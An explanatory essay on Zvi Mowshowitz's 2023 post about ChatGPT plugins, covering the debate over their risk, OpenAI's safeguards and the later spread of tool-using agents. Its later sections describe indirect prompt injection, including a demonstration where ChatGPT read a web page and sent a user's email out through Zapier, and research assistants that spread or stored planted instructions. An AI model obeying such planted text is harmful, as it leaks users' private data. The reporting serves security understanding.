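# Zvi Mowshowitz's "GPT-4 Plugs In" on connecting language models to tools

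## What did OpenAI launch, and what does the post say about it?

"GPT-4 Plugs In" is a short blog post that Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in late March 2023 in response to OpenAI's launch of plugins for ChatGPT. The plugins let the chatbot fetch information from the web, run code and use other companies' services. Mowshowitz is an American writer and a former professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering. He writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase and cross-posts it to LessWrong, a forum where many readers worry that advanced AI could escape human control. In early 2023 he was publishing a weekly round-up of AI news, and the plugin post came out between "AI #4", on the release of GPT-4, and "AI #5".

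GPT-4 was then OpenAI's newest language model, a program that generates text by continuing the text it receives. OpenAI released it to paying ChatGPT subscribers on 14 March 2023, according to the company's *ChatGPT release notes*. Its training data ended in September 2021, so it had no information about later events. It also could not act outside the chat window, so it could write a travel plan but not book the trip. Mowshowitz thought these two limits destroyed most of the model's value for many everyday jobs. For those he was using Perplexity or Google's Bard, rival products that could draw on the current web.

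### The launch of 23 March 2023

OpenAI set out its remedy in *ChatGPT plugins* (2023). A plugin, in ChatGPT from 2023 to 2024, was an outside service that the model could call during a conversation. Twelve companies had built the first ones. Eleven of these companies covered travel (Expedia and KAYAK), restaurant bookings (OpenTable), groceries (Instacart), shopping (Klarna and Shopify), workplace messages (Slack), language lessons (Speak), help with family life (Milo), legal and political data (FiscalNote), and mathematics and reference data (Wolfram). The twelfth, Zapier, passes data and commands between a user's online accounts. It had the widest reach, and Mowshowitz returns to it more than once.

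OpenAI hosted two plugins of its own. The browser searched the web through Microsoft's Bing and read pages as text. The code interpreter let the model write programs in Python and run them on OpenAI's machines. Users could upload files to it and download the results. OpenAI recommended it for solving mathematical problems, analysing data and converting files between formats. The company also published the code of a retrieval plugin, which developers could run on their own servers. This plugin searched a store of files, notes or emails for the passages closest to a user's question and added them to the conversation.

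OpenAI opened a waitlist and at first admitted only a small number of developers and subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version. It presented the slow start as part of its policy of iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in stages to learn from real use.

### How a plugin worked

Plugins depended on APIs, which are interfaces through which one program calls another. For example, a travel site's API might accept two airports and a date and return a list of flights. People also use the term for the paid access that let developers build OpenAI's models into their own programs, and much of Mowshowitz's argument depends on this second meaning.

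To offer a plugin, a developer started with a new or existing API for the model to call. The developer then published a specification in OpenAPI, a standard format, listing the requests that the service would accept. The developer also published a manifest, a short file with the plugin's name, the address of the specification and two descriptions, one for people and one for the model. In OpenAI's example, a to-do list plugin, the description for the model is a single plain phrase about managing a user's to-dos.

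At the start of a conversation, the user chose which plugins to enable. ChatGPT then put their documentation into the model's context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. This left less room for the conversation. One commenter on LessWrong estimated that many plugin descriptions took up more than 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) each, which he understood to be an eighth of the window. Another replied that a plugin took up no space until the user enabled it.

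With the documentation in its context, the model could answer a question in prose or generate a request to a plugin. The service's response to a request entered the context as text, and the model continued writing from there.

Stephen Wolfram, the founder of the software company Wolfram Research, had already done this exchange by hand. He recounts in *Wolfram|Alpha as the Way to Bring Computational Knowledge Superpowers to ChatGPT* (Wolfram, 2023) that in January he asked ChatGPT for the distance between Chicago and Tokyo and got a wrong figure. He then asked Wolfram|Alpha, his company's engine for computing answers from curated data, and gave ChatGPT the result. ChatGPT accepted the correction and answered correctly the next time he asked.

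In *ChatGPT Gets Its "Wolfram Superpowers"!*, Wolfram (2023) asked again how far it is from Tokyo to Chicago, this time with the plugin on. The model wrote a query for Wolfram|Alpha, which computed the distance and sent back text, and the model worked the figure into a sentence. When Wolfram then asked to see the path, he also got a map. A box labeled "Used Wolfram" opened to show the query and the reply, so a user could check that the number was computed and not made up by the model.

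ChatGPT's queries to Wolfram could be very short. In Wolfram's *Q&A from April 18, 2023*, a staff member reported asking ChatGPT for a poem about the world's five tallest buildings, with their heights, locations and a labelled chart. ChatGPT sent Wolfram only the words "5 tallest buildings in the world" and wrote the poem from the results. The chart never appeared, though ChatGPT produced code for drawing one.

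Some questions took several rounds. When Wolfram asked how big Mercury is, the first reply was about the wrong Mercury, so ChatGPT had to query again. ChatGPT could also write programs in his company's Wolfram Language, and revise and rerun them if they produced errors. The company guided ChatGPT with instructions in plain English, some in capital letters, but it still sometimes failed to follow them. ChatGPT could also use several plugins in sequence. In Wolfram's *Q&A from April 17, 2023*, staff gave the example of getting the price of a trip from Expedia and passing it to Wolfram for further calculation.

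ChatGPT was unreliable at deciding whether to call a plugin. Michael Loukides tested this for O'Reilly's *ChatGPT, Now with Plugins*. When he asked whether a 16-digit number was prime, ChatGPT sent the question to Wolfram and returned the right factors, whereas earlier attempts without the plugin had produced wrong ones. When he asked for the sum of 123456789 and 98776543321, ChatGPT did the addition itself and got it wrong. Loukides could not work out how complex a problem had to be before ChatGPT would call Wolfram. Even a successful call guaranteed only the part of the answer that the plugin supplied. Staff at Wolfram warned that the model could still make things up in its own reasoning around a correct result.

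Plugins also gave strangers a way to instruct the model. Whatever a plugin returned entered the same context as the user's own words, and the model could not reliably tell the two apart. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants text in a web page, email or document, and a model that reads the text obeys it as if it came from the user. For instance, a page of hotel reviews could contain a hidden instruction to forward the user's emails.

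Running code raised a different problem, because a faulty or malicious program can damage whatever it reaches. OpenAI therefore ran the code interpreter in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep code from affecting anything outside it. The back-and-forth over Mercury was a small, brief version of an agent, a model run in a loop so that it chooses actions, receives their results and continues towards a goal with little human input.

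### Mowshowitz's reaction

Mowshowitz is mostly pleased in the first of the post's three parts, "GPT-4 Right Out of the Box", and expects a huge upgrade. He goes through the partners, writing that "Wolfram means Can Do Math", and likes the idea that Zapier could give the model a user's own data as context.

Mowshowitz reports that more than 80 unannounced plugins already existed. He says anyone could reveal them by removing one parameter from an API call, and could then use them because the only checks ran on the user's side of the connection. His sarcastic comment is "Sounds secure." Much of the post is written this way, with a fact or a quotation from OpenAI followed by a few deadpan words. He also mocks the industry's habit of building everything to do with AI in Python, which he associates with stolen data and unnoticed bugs.

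The second part is headed "So, About That Commitment To Safety and Moving Slowly And All That". Mowshowitz begins with the plain-English instructions, which he ironically recommends as the way to write secure code, and with Zapier's access to private accounts. He then goes through OpenAI's safety text passage by passage. OpenAI had employed a red team, people asked to find ways a system can fail or be misused before its release, and it listed several troubling things the team found. Mowshowitz reads this as an admission of many problems, discovered by people who were "checking for the wrong kind of problem". He accepts that the limits on the browser and the code interpreter are real, but doubts they will hold when a user can turn to a different plugin.

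Mowshowitz does not want every restriction tightened. He sees Bing's filter on search results as double censorship, because the model is already trained against objectionable content. He fears that the best tools will treat everyone like a twelve-year-old and so push people towards open-source models.

In the third part, "Ships That Have Sailed", he argues against himself. Developers with API access could already put GPT-4 inside their own programs, connect it to other software and run it in loops, so anything dangerous about the combination was possible before the launch. He lists four ways plugins might still add risk. He had at first missed one of them, OpenAI's training of the model to use plugins, and revised the post after a commenter objected. In the revised post, he concludes that plugins make an enormous practical difference to users but probably not a very large fundamental one.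 He adds that outsiders had already got the plugins working with Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama.

At the end of the post, Mowshowitz describes a series of new AI products that ask people to share all their information, so that the model has the context it needs, and often all their permissions, so that it can act for them. He has no idea how anyone could be in a position to trust that, and he closes by predicting, "We are clearly not going to be thinking all of this through."

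The post's argument is loose. Mowshowitz treats the launch as reckless in the middle of the post, then concedes at the end that much of the recklessness had already happened when OpenAI sold access to the model. He connects the two points by saying that the launch taught him how much weight the people involved put on safety and good habits. That complaint is narrower than the jokes suggest, and easier to defend.

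### Was it GPT-4?

One commenter disputed the title, arguing that the plugin model was probably a version of GPT-3.5, GPT-4's weaker predecessor. The commenter said that the model had a green icon instead of GPT-4's black one, seemed faster and had no message cap, and that OpenAI's announcement did not mention GPT-4. The announcement does mention GPT-4, but only in a reference to a safety document. OpenAI's release notes don't settle the question either, because the 23 March entry refers only to "experimental" models.

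Other evidence from that spring supports the commenter. Olga (2023) opened a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *what chatgpt version do openai plugins use, please?*, in which a user inferred on 10 April that plugins used GPT-3.5. The user based this on the model's internal name, "text-davinci-002-plugins", and wished for official confirmation. Search Engine Journal labelled the early version of browsing ChatGPT 3.5. A week after the forum exchange, Wolfram staff told an audience that their plugin ran on GPT-3.5 and agreed that a user could then have either GPT-4 or plugins, but not both. As staff of a launch partner, they should have known, but they referred the questioner to the same forum thread, so the two sources are not fully independent.

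However, one LessWrong commenter had pasted more than 18,000 tokens of code and conversation into the plugin model and believed it had a 32,000-token window, which would suggest GPT-4. He was not sure whether ChatGPT had silently dropped some of the text, and his impression is weak evidence compared with a partner's direct statement.

Plugins switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 on or about 12 May 2023, the day OpenAI began extending browsing and plugins to all Plus subscribers as a test version. Late that evening, in *NEW ChatGPT UI and more GPT-4 cap*, bichengC (2023) hoped OpenAI would bring GPT-3.5 back for plugins. In another forum thread, *Plugin only works with gpt-4?*, a user complained that only GPT-3.5 had been available the day before and now only GPT-4 was. The complaint appears above a 13 May post by Panda_kk, so it was written within a day or so of that date. Developers disliked the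 switch because GPT-4 was limited to 25 messages every three hours, too few for testing. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT Plus is getting a massive upgrade* also told readers to turn the new features on under GPT-4.

The title was about seven weeks early, though Mowshowitz did write that GPT-4 was "going to get a huge upgrade soon", and it got that upgrade in May. While people were arguing in the comments on his post, the model being connected to Zapier and Expedia was almost certainly the weaker one.

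## Did plugins add any risk that developers' access had not already created?

Mowshowitz mocks the plugin launch, then considers the best objection to his mockery, that developers could already do what plugins do through the API. A developer could have a Python program act on GPT-4's answer and feed the result back to the model for another round, and the program could reach whatever the developer's accounts could reach. By this argument, if that was dangerous, it was dangerous before the launch, and plugins only saved people some work.

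Others had the same thought. On 24 March 2023 the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, known online as davidad (2023), pointed out that OpenAI had cut its code interpreter off from the internet while giving ChatGPT more than 50,000 actions across 5,000 apps through Zapier. One reply asked him what this enabled that the API had not.

Developers were already connecting language models to tools before OpenAI launched plugins. On 17 March, six days before the launch, the programmer Simon Willison published *A simple Python implementation of the ReAct pattern for LLMs* (Willison, 2023). In the ReAct ("reason" and "act") pattern, a developer prompts the model to write down a thought and then name an action, such as a Wikipedia search or a calculation. A short program carries out the action and pastes the result back as an observation, and the model continues. Willison opened by noting that giving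 an AI access to tools was a popular nightmare scenario, and added, "Let's do that now!" The same day, he linked on his blog to an essay by Matt Webb, who observed that a steep cut in OpenAI's prices had made such loops far cheaper to run. OpenAI acknowledged in the plugin announcement that many developers were trying similar ideas.

Mowshowitz slightly overstates the objection when he writes that users could already do everything OpenAI was doing. The GPT-4 API also had a waitlist, and in April he called himself one of the "clowns without proper access" to it. But the first plugins almost certainly ran on GPT-3.5, which developers could call without that waitlist, so the comparison still holds.

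### The four answers

Mowshowitz lists four ways in which plugins might still add risk:

- Ordinary people would find a connected model easier to use and would trust it more, including people who cannot write code.
- Developers would find connections easier to build and better rewarded, so they would build many more of them.
- Everyone could get into very bad habits.
- OpenAI could train the model to use plugins well, which outsiders could not do.

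The training point is about what the model can do, while the others are about how many people would connect it to tools and how carefully they would do it.

A LessWrong commenter gave the best argument for the point about trust. Someone who has to work out alone how to connect a model to private files probably also has the time and skill to ask why no company offers this and whether it is wise. Once OpenAI offers it, users assume that somebody clever has already checked. The commenter had wanted to give ChatGPT a set of papers and a memory of past conversations, but saw the privacy risk and assumed that was why no company offered it. Weeks later, OpenAI did. This is armchair psychology, but the API objection doesn't account for how much more a person who builds a connection knows about what could go wrong than someone who only uses it.

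Within a day of the launch, Willison tested how easy it was to build a plugin. In *I built a ChatGPT plugin to answer questions about data hosted in Datasette* (Willison, 2023), he connected ChatGPT to a database behind Datasette, his open-source tool for publishing data online. He wrote about seventy words of instructions and had ChatGPT draft a machine-readable description of the API, because he had never used that format before. When he asked for the most popular Datasette add-ons, the model wrote a database query, received five rows and turned them into a readable list.

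It also invented answers a couple of times after looking up the real ones. Willison suspected that ChatGPT was silently cutting long results to fit its context window and making up what was missing. He called this "an extremely serious problem" for a tool that queries databases. So building tools had become about as easy as Mowshowitz feared, and that included unreliable ones. ChatGPT did label the plugin "UNVERIFIED" on screen, which slightly offset the impression of official approval.

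The point about habits is harder to test because the habits were older than the plugins. Willison's joke about the nightmare scenario shows that hobbyists were cheerfully giving models tools a week earlier, though plugins could still spread the behaviour.

### How the training point got into the post

Mowshowitz at first assumed that plugins worked by prompt engineering, which means rewording the instructions to the model until it behaves as intended. If so, any competent developer could copy them. A commenter called the passage "straight misinformation". He argued that a developer can describe a tool to GPT-4, but if the model misreads the description or relies too much on a poor tool, it will keep making the same mistake. OpenAI could correct the mistake with further training, and training on many different tools would probably give the model a general skill at using them.

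Mowshowitz thanked the commenter, said he would read Stephen Wolfram's account before deciding, and asked him to write "this is wrong" in future instead of "misinformation". Mowshowitz then revised the post. The commenter gave a partial apology but complained that Mowshowitz ignored most criticism.

The commenter was right on the main point but had overstated his evidence. When another reader asked whether OpenAI had said that the model already knew the plugins from training, he replied that he was inferring it, because "plugins would simply not work otherwise." He relied on an estimate that a single plugin description could fill an eighth of an 8,000-token window, so eight of them would leave no room for a conversation.

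But only enabled plugins took up space, and according to Timms (2026), in *What Happened to ChatGPT Plugins?*, a user could combine three in one conversation. By the commenter's figures, three plugins would fill three-eighths of the window. If the plugin model had only the 4,000-token window then standard for GPT-3.5, they would fill an uncomfortable three-quarters. But a plugin with seventy words of instructions, like Willison's, would need much less. Documentation could therefore take up much of the window, but this arithmetic doesn't settle whether OpenAI had trained the model.

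The commenter had better evidence in a phrase he quoted from OpenAI, "An experimental model that knows when and how to use plugins".

### Training or prompting?

OpenAI seems to have used both. Wolfram writes that ChatGPT received the documentation in its context and had also "been taught when to reach out to the Wolfram plugin". This passage changed Mowshowitz's mind.

Yet the same essay also discusses at length the "plugin prompt", the plain-English instructions that ChatGPT sometimes failed to follow. Wolfram compares writing it to wrangling an animal. Training did not make ChatGPT call the plugin reliably either. Given a string of letters, ChatGPT guessed that it was a DNA sequence but did not call the plugin until the user typed "Use Wolfram". Wolfram expected such lapses to be fixed eventually "in training or in the prompt", so he does not seem to have cared much which.

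Willison also repeated warnings in his instructions because ChatGPT kept trying a database command that Datasette did not allow. He later suspected that ChatGPT had not been reloading the instructions while he edited them, so his prompting may have failed less often than it seemed to.

Two facts suggest that ChatGPT did not need training on a particular plugin to use it. Willison's plugin was a day old, so OpenAI cannot have trained the model on it. Outsiders had also connected the plugins to Claude and Llama, which OpenAI had not trained. Most likely, training made ChatGPT generally ready to use outside tools and somewhat familiar with launch partners such as Wolfram, and documentation supplied the rest. The commenter also claimed that OpenAI was refining the model by reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor Wolfram's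 essay confirms this.

### "Huge", but not fundamental

Mowshowitz judges plugins to be a huge practical change but probably not a large fundamental one. These judgments are in tension, especially since the revised post calls plugins "substantially stronger than improvised alternatives" because training saves context and avoids confusion.

Both claims can be true if "fundamental" refers to what is possible and "practical" to what people do. But Mowshowitz had asked about risk, and the answer depends on the harm. If one skilled attacker can do the damage, or if a model is dangerous as soon as anyone connects it to tools, then the API had already created the risk. Leaked emails and botched purchases, however, increase with the number of users. For those harms, a huge practical change is a large change in risk, and Mowshowitz understates what plugins add.

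One commenter thought both sides were looking at the wrong product, because plugins were only a demonstration of GPT-4 as "a bureaucracy engine". The commenter expected the lasting change to be ordinary software in which many procedures contain a rule-following model that can call other procedures. Nobody had built programs that way with human staff, the commenter argued, because following such nuanced rules takes someone like a specialist lawyer, who is far too slow and expensive. If this is right, much of the new risk would arise inside other companies' programs, where the public would see no plugin menu. The commenter assumed that GPT-4 on the API had received the same training in tool use as the plugin version, which nobody outside OpenAI could confirm in March.

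### Auto-GPT and function calling

Within days of the launch, the game designer Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT, a program that turned GPT-4 into a rough agent, which Mowshowitz covered in *On AutoGPT* (Mowshowitz, 2023). When a user gave it a goal, the program had GPT-4 write a list of tasks, rank them and carry them out, using add-ons for browsing and other access. It kept notes in an external memory to check its progress and add new tasks. It quickly became number one on GitHub, the site where programmers share code.

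Auto-GPT is the strongest support for the API objection, because an outsider built the loop using developer access, without ChatGPT's plugins. It also weakens the claim that people need a company's approval before they get careless, since somebody soon set up ChaosGPT with instructions to cause mayhem and destroy humanity.

But Mowshowitz wrote that Auto-GPT had accomplished "Nothing, absolutely nothing", though he then allowed for some reports of useful market research. The program strayed from its tasks, got caught in loops and left work half-finished. This fits the argument that a model without the right training keeps repeating its mistakes, although poor memory and crude planning could also explain much of it.

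Mowshowitz was glad that people were trying to turn language models into agents. Since they were certain to do so sooner or later, he wanted them to do it while the models were weak. Otherwise the world would face an "agent overhang", in which somebody wraps a very capable model in agent code and a dangerous agent suddenly appears. With weak agents, people might get warnings and chances to correct errors. The same reasoning applies to plugins, and it makes some of the added risk in 2023 seem worth accepting, provided that people learn from the failures.

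On 13 June 2023, twelve weeks after the plugin launch, OpenAI announced in *Function calling and other API updates* (OpenAI, 2023) that it had fine-tuned new versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, meaning it had trained the finished models further, to detect when a request needed an outside function. Developers had previously lacked models with this training. A developer sends the model descriptions of the available functions along with the user's message. If the user asks to email Anya about coffee next Friday, the model returns a structured call to a send-email function, with fields for the recipient and the text. The developer's own program then decides whether to run it. Willison described the feature as in effect the ReAct pattern with models that OpenAI had trained for it.

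OpenAI credited fine-tuning with making function calling's connections more reliable, which supports Mowshowitz's point about training. But function calling also gave API developers an advantage that only ChatGPT had had, so the objection that they could already connect the model to tools became stronger than when he wrote it down. The commenter who expected rule-followers inside ordinary software now had the tool for building them.

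### Few people used the plugins

The expected surge in use didn't come. The test version that reached all paying subscribers in May 2023 offered more than 70 plugins, according to Analytics Drift's *OpenAI Rolling Out ChatGPT Plugins to Plus Users*. That is no more than the 80 or so hidden plugins Mowshowitz had reported in March.

By early June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told about twenty developers that plugins other than browsing did not seem to have product-market fit, meaning that too few people wanted them. Raza Habib, head of the software company Humanloop, attended the meeting and reported the remark in *OpenAI's plans according to Sam Altman* (Habib, 2023). Altman also suggested that many people who thought they wanted their apps inside ChatGPT really wanted ChatGPT inside their apps. He did not expect to bring plugins to the API soon, although OpenAI had announced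 that plan in March. Habib's original page now shows only a notice that OpenAI asked for the content to be removed, but the remark can still be found in saved copies and other people's accounts.

Willison recognised the pattern in his own use. He relied on browsing and the code interpreter every day, but had not made a habit of using any plugin from an outside developer. Rickard (2023), in *ChatGPT Plugins Don't Have PMF*, offered several possible reasons. GPT-4 picked the wrong plugin or failed to chain several calls reliably. Chat was an awkward way to do things that take a few clicks on a website. And users might reach GPT-4's message cap before they found a plugin useful.

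All this counts against the first two answers. Mowshowitz had predicted that easy connections would attract masses of users and reward their builders, but outside plugins did neither in 2023. His word "huge" better fits the browser and the code interpreter, which were OpenAI's own tools and the ones it had restricted most.

OpenAI soon replaced plugins with GPTs, custom versions of ChatGPT that anyone could set up without writing code and that could also call outside services. At its developer conference on 6 November 2023, it promoted GPTs and, Gizmodo reported, took plugins off ChatGPT's home screen. Users could start no new plugin conversations after 19 March 2024, and existing ones ended on 9 April. OpenAI said, in a statement quoted by Techopedia's *The End of ChatGPT Plugins*, that GPTs now had "full feature parity" with plugins. OpenAI's closing notice put the number of plugins in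 the store at a little more than 1,000, though Gizmodo writes of "thousands". Timms counts hundreds of thousands of GPTs in the store that opened in January 2024. Making it easier to build did eventually lead people to build far more, though many GPTs were only sets of instructions with no outside service attached.

### The Model Context Protocol and the spread of agents

In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI called the plugin format an early attempt at a standard and predicted that open ones would follow. The standard that prevailed came from a competitor, Anthropic, which released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. A service that follows MCP lists its tools, with a description and the inputs for each, and any compatible AI program can call them. OpenAI adopted MCP in 2025. That October, it announced a kit for building apps inside ChatGPT on top of the protocol (Orland, 2025,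 *OpenAI wants to make ChatGPT into a universal app frontend*).

MCP let developers build one connection for several assistants, whereas a plugin officially served only ChatGPT's users. Timms, whose company sells a shared email inbox, says that it built one MCP server with 47 tools and that both ChatGPT and Claude can use it. He has a product to promote, but it is plausible that developers gain more from building this way. Mowshowitz's second answer was that developers would build many more connections once the work became cheaper and better rewarded. This came true about two years late, through MCP rather than plugins.

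OpenAI later revived the plugin name. On 9 July 2026 it replaced its App Directory with a Plugin Directory, according to Tech Dev Notes' *ChatGPT Web* (2026), and launched ChatGPT Work, an agent for long research tasks and for work across several apps and files. In October OpenAI stopped affected business customers from creating new GPTs and directed them to a Plugin Creator instead, as its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) record. The new plugins bundle instructions and apps. In 2023 the user had to enable a plugin before the conversation began. ChatGPT is now supposed to be able to recommend and install one partway through, although Alpic, a company that helps developers build such apps, had not yet seen this work. Some plugins also carry an "OpenAI Verified" badge, which OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* describes as the result of a review for quality and reliability. The commenter's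 worry that people would take an official offering for a safe one applies more strongly in 2026.

The loop that Mowshowitz described in 2023 has become the usual meaning of "agent". Willison (2025) settled on the definition "LLMs calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Many of these agents don't rely on any company's plugin menu. In 2026 programmers took up OpenClaw and its imitations, which Willison describes as generally running on people's own hardware and taking instructions through messaging apps. One of them, NanoClaw, has a core of only about 4,000 lines of code. These successors to Auto-GPT support the API objection better than anything available in March 2023.

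The number of available connections explains little of this growth. davidad's figures for Zapier in 2023 were 5,000 apps and over 50,000 actions. Zapier now advertises more than 9,000 apps and 40,000 actions through MCP. The company may count actions differently today, but a model could already reach thousands of apps in the week plugins launched. It mostly lacked the ability to use them well over many steps. Better models have this ability, partly because of the kind of training that Mowshowitz had left out of his first version.

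## Were OpenAI's safeguards enough, and could users trust a model with their accounts?

OpenAI published its safety plans along with the plugins, and Mowshowitz answers them almost line by line. OpenAI acknowledged that plugins could take harmful or unintended actions and help people defraud or mislead others. Its red team had found that plugins without safeguards could carry out sophisticated prompt injection, send fraudulent and spam emails, bypass safety restrictions and misuse the information they received. The company said it was using these findings to restrict risky behaviour, show users more clearly what a plugin was doing, and decide how gradually to widen access.

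Mowshowitz called OpenAI's safeguards "Better than nothing. Not super comforting." He doesn't explain his remark that the testers were "checking for the wrong kind of problem". He probably meant that they looked for people misusing plugins, while he and many LessWrong readers worried about what a capable model might do by itself once connected. Commenters on davidad's post about the launch argued about this risk. One said the model had no goals, so giving it real-world controls was dangerous only in the way a self-driving car is. Someone answered that a model without goals can still simulate something that has them, as when Bing's chatbot threatened to expose a user's personal information.

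Many of the people who had tested GPT-4 were kinder to OpenAI. They told the Financial Times (2023) that the company had assessed the model's safety rigorously before the launch, and some had seen its answers become considerably safer during testing. But they were talking about problems like toxic language and requests for help with cyberattacks, and a model that handles those well could still mishandle somebody's email account.

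### The read-only browser and the closed sandbox

OpenAI's browser could make only GET requests, the kind a program sends to fetch a page. It could not submit forms, so it could not buy or post anything. OpenAI said this limit reduced certain risks without eliminating them. The browser also ran separately from the rest of OpenAI's systems and listed the sites it had visited. Mowshowitz wondered how long the limit to GET requests would last, and noted that for now users would need a different plugin to do anything else on the web. In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that could click buttons and fill in forms on websites.

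The code interpreter ran behind a firewall with no internet access and a cap on the computing resources each session could use. OpenAI admitted that this made the tool less useful and called it "the right initial tradeoff". In the next sentence it described outside plugins as "a safety-first method of connecting our models to the outside world". Mowshowitz objected that another plugin could get around the sandbox, and davidad made the same point by contrasting the sandbox with Zapier. One person who replied to him suspected that some of Zapier's actions came close to running code, and gave a 40% chance that someone would find a way to run code with them within a couple of weeks.

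The contrast is a little unfair to OpenAI. A program with internet access can attempt almost anything, whereas a Zapier action is a defined operation, such as sending an email, on an account the user has chosen to link, so it is reasonable to block the first and allow the second. But the sandbox doesn't protect anyone from a defined operation that the model performs at the wrong time or for the wrong person. Much of that protection depended on the outside plugins and OpenAI's rules for them.

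*LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) describes those rules. Developers had to encrypt their connections to ChatGPT, ask for confirmation before a request that might change a user's data, and require a login if the plugin acted on the user's behalf. OpenAI reviewed plugins before listing them and said it would remove any that changed afterwards. Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner judged these measures a step in the right direction but insufficient. Some developers' experience also suggested that OpenAI did not fully enforce them.

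### Two lapses before the plugins had properly started

Mowshowitz also had evidence that OpenAI was careless with ordinary software. *ChatGPT Plug-ins* (Tsai, 2023) reproduces the hacker rez0's discovery of the 80 or so unreleased plugins, including one for cryptocurrency prices and one called "DAN", also the name of a well-known trick for getting ChatGPT to ignore its rules. OpenAI had left permission checks to software that the user controls, which programmers learn early not to do. Tsai quotes a commenter who could not reconcile this with OpenAI's claim to take security very seriously.

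The post then alludes to "that other little issue that happened recently", apparently the data leak of 20 March, three days before the launch. According to OpenAI, a server change triggered a bug in an open-source Python library that could send one user's data to another. Some users saw the titles of other people's chats and possibly the first message of someone else's new conversation. The bug may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. These included names, email and payment addresses, and the type, expiry date and last four digits of credit cards, but never full card numbers.

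OpenAI believed that very few details had reached a stranger, because someone had to open a misdirected email or visit the subscription page during those hours. It took ChatGPT offline, helped the library's maintainers fix the bug, added checks that stored data belonged to the person requesting it, and contacted the users affected.

Neither lapse involved the language model. The hidden plugins seem more embarrassing than harmful, since rez0 did not report using them to reach anyone else's data. The leak is stronger evidence for Mowshowitz's concerns, because it exposed some users' billing details to other users when OpenAI was about to invite people to connect their email and work accounts to ChatGPT.

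### All your data and all your permissions

Mowshowitz ends the post worried about products that ask for all of a user's information and permissions. He gave his reasons a few days later in *AI #5*, in a part headed "Trust Me, I'm an AI". A start-up was promising an assistant that would write a new app for every request and run it with all the user's permissions. Mowshowitz wanted to try such things and expected them to be very valuable if they worked, but he stayed off the waitlist. He preferred the approach of Microsoft and Google, whose assistants would do specific things that the user could review, using permissions the user had already given a major corporation. He also thought Rewind, which records what a person does and recalls it later, was both safer and less useful because it didn't act on what it recorded.

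Mowshowitz argued that the yearly chance of a data breach or identity theft would not have to be very high to make these products a bad deal. Suppose an assistant saves someone $500 worth of time a year, and a theft of all their accounts would cost them $25,000. A 2% yearly chance of theft cancels the whole benefit. He also wanted to limit how many companies could lose his credentials to a hacker. He accepted that the number would not be zero, but wrote that "The next best number is one." A user who reached Gmail through Zapier and ChatGPT depended on three companies: Google, Zapier and OpenAI.

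That calculation requires an estimate of the danger, and in March 2023 nobody had a good one. An expert quoted in MIT Technology Review's *Three ways AI chatbots are a security disaster* (2023) expected connecting ChatGPT to the internet to be "pretty much a disaster" for security and privacy. The best evidence for this came from a paper that researchers had first released in February, before plugins existed.

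### Prompt injection in the laboratory

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, tested prompt injection through web pages and emails. They called this indirect because the attacker is not the person typing. They built a mock assistant on OpenAI's models, including GPT-4, and gave it tools to search, open web addresses, read and send email, look up contacts and store notes. All the tools returned prepared content, so the assistant had no access to real accounts. They also tested Bing Chat, a real product running on GPT-4, and GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers.

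The mock email assistant passed a planted instruction on to the user's contacts, which could affect their assistants too. Another version of the assistant stored an instruction in its notes and followed it again after a reset. Bing Chat gave deliberately wrong summaries and tried to persuade a user to reveal his real name. The researchers had told it only to be persuasive without raising suspicion, and had not scripted the conversation. Bing also refused some instructions when a user typed them but followed them when they appeared in a web page. The attack on Copilot was much less effective inside larger programs.

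These demonstrations were chosen to show what was possible, so users can't judge from them how likely an attack is to succeed. But they show that the weakness lay in the models rather than in any one product. Greshake and colleagues concluded that effective defences were lacking.

### Prompt injection against real plugins

Eight weeks after the launch, someone showed the same thing with real plugins. On 19 May 2023, a week after OpenAI began opening plugins to all paying subscribers, Willison (2023) reported in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen* the first working demonstration he had seen of private data leaking through them. The security researcher Johann Rehberger asked ChatGPT to read a web page. ChatGPT then fetched his latest email through Zapier and sent a summary of it to an outside address without asking him.

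An outside plugin had read the page, so the limits on OpenAI's own browser did not apply. Mowshowitz had predicted that gap in the post, and davidad had singled out Zapier, the service that supplied the email. The red team also deserves credit, since the first item on its list was prompt injection, the right kind of problem to check for in the plugins people used in 2023.

Zapier responded promptly by requiring users to confirm such actions. *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, stresses that the confirmation must happen where only the user can give it, because a hijacked ChatGPT could approve a request made inside the chat. Rehberger wanted OpenAI to solve the problem for every plugin by stopping one plugin from triggering another and by showing users what data was about to be sent and where. OpenAI added guidance about user confirmation, but Embrace The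 Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities* criticizes the company for continuing to accept powerful plugins with security flaws and for still having no general protection.

Mowshowitz covered the demonstration in *AI #13* and called patching such attacks "a game of whack-a-mole". He also quoted Rich Harang, who thought the problem would go away if a model could use other services only with the rights of the person it was working for. Mowshowitz agreed with the aim but found Harang "hopelessly optimistic". The email case supports Mowshowitz, because ChatGPT was using Rehberger's own rights, which he had granted so that it could read his mail. Harang's rule would stop an assistant from opening one customer's files for another, but it wouldn't stop the assistant from opening a customer's own files when the customer didn't want it to.

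In the same issue, Mowshowitz asked how safe Zapier was in practice. Some commenters had used it and it seemed harmless. "I haven't dared," he wrote. Both attitudes make sense, because if one user in a thousand loses an inbox, nearly everyone who tries the product will still report that it is fine.

### An audit of the plugin store

Between 6 June and 31 July 2023, Iqbal and colleagues examined 268 plugins from OpenAI's store and a few later ones. They read each plugin's description and technical specification, noted what data it collected and which accounts it linked to, and compared this with a list of possible attacks. When a plugin looked capable of one, they installed it and used the feature in question. They counted these capabilities, among others:

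| What the plugin could be in a position to do | Plugins |
|---|---|
| Manipulate users | 37 |
| Harvest user data | 35 |
| Take over a user's account with another service | 27 |
| Capture requests on a whole topic | 14 |
| Capture requests meant for another plugin | 12 |
| Take control of the ChatGPT session | 6 |
| Take over a user's machine | 2 |

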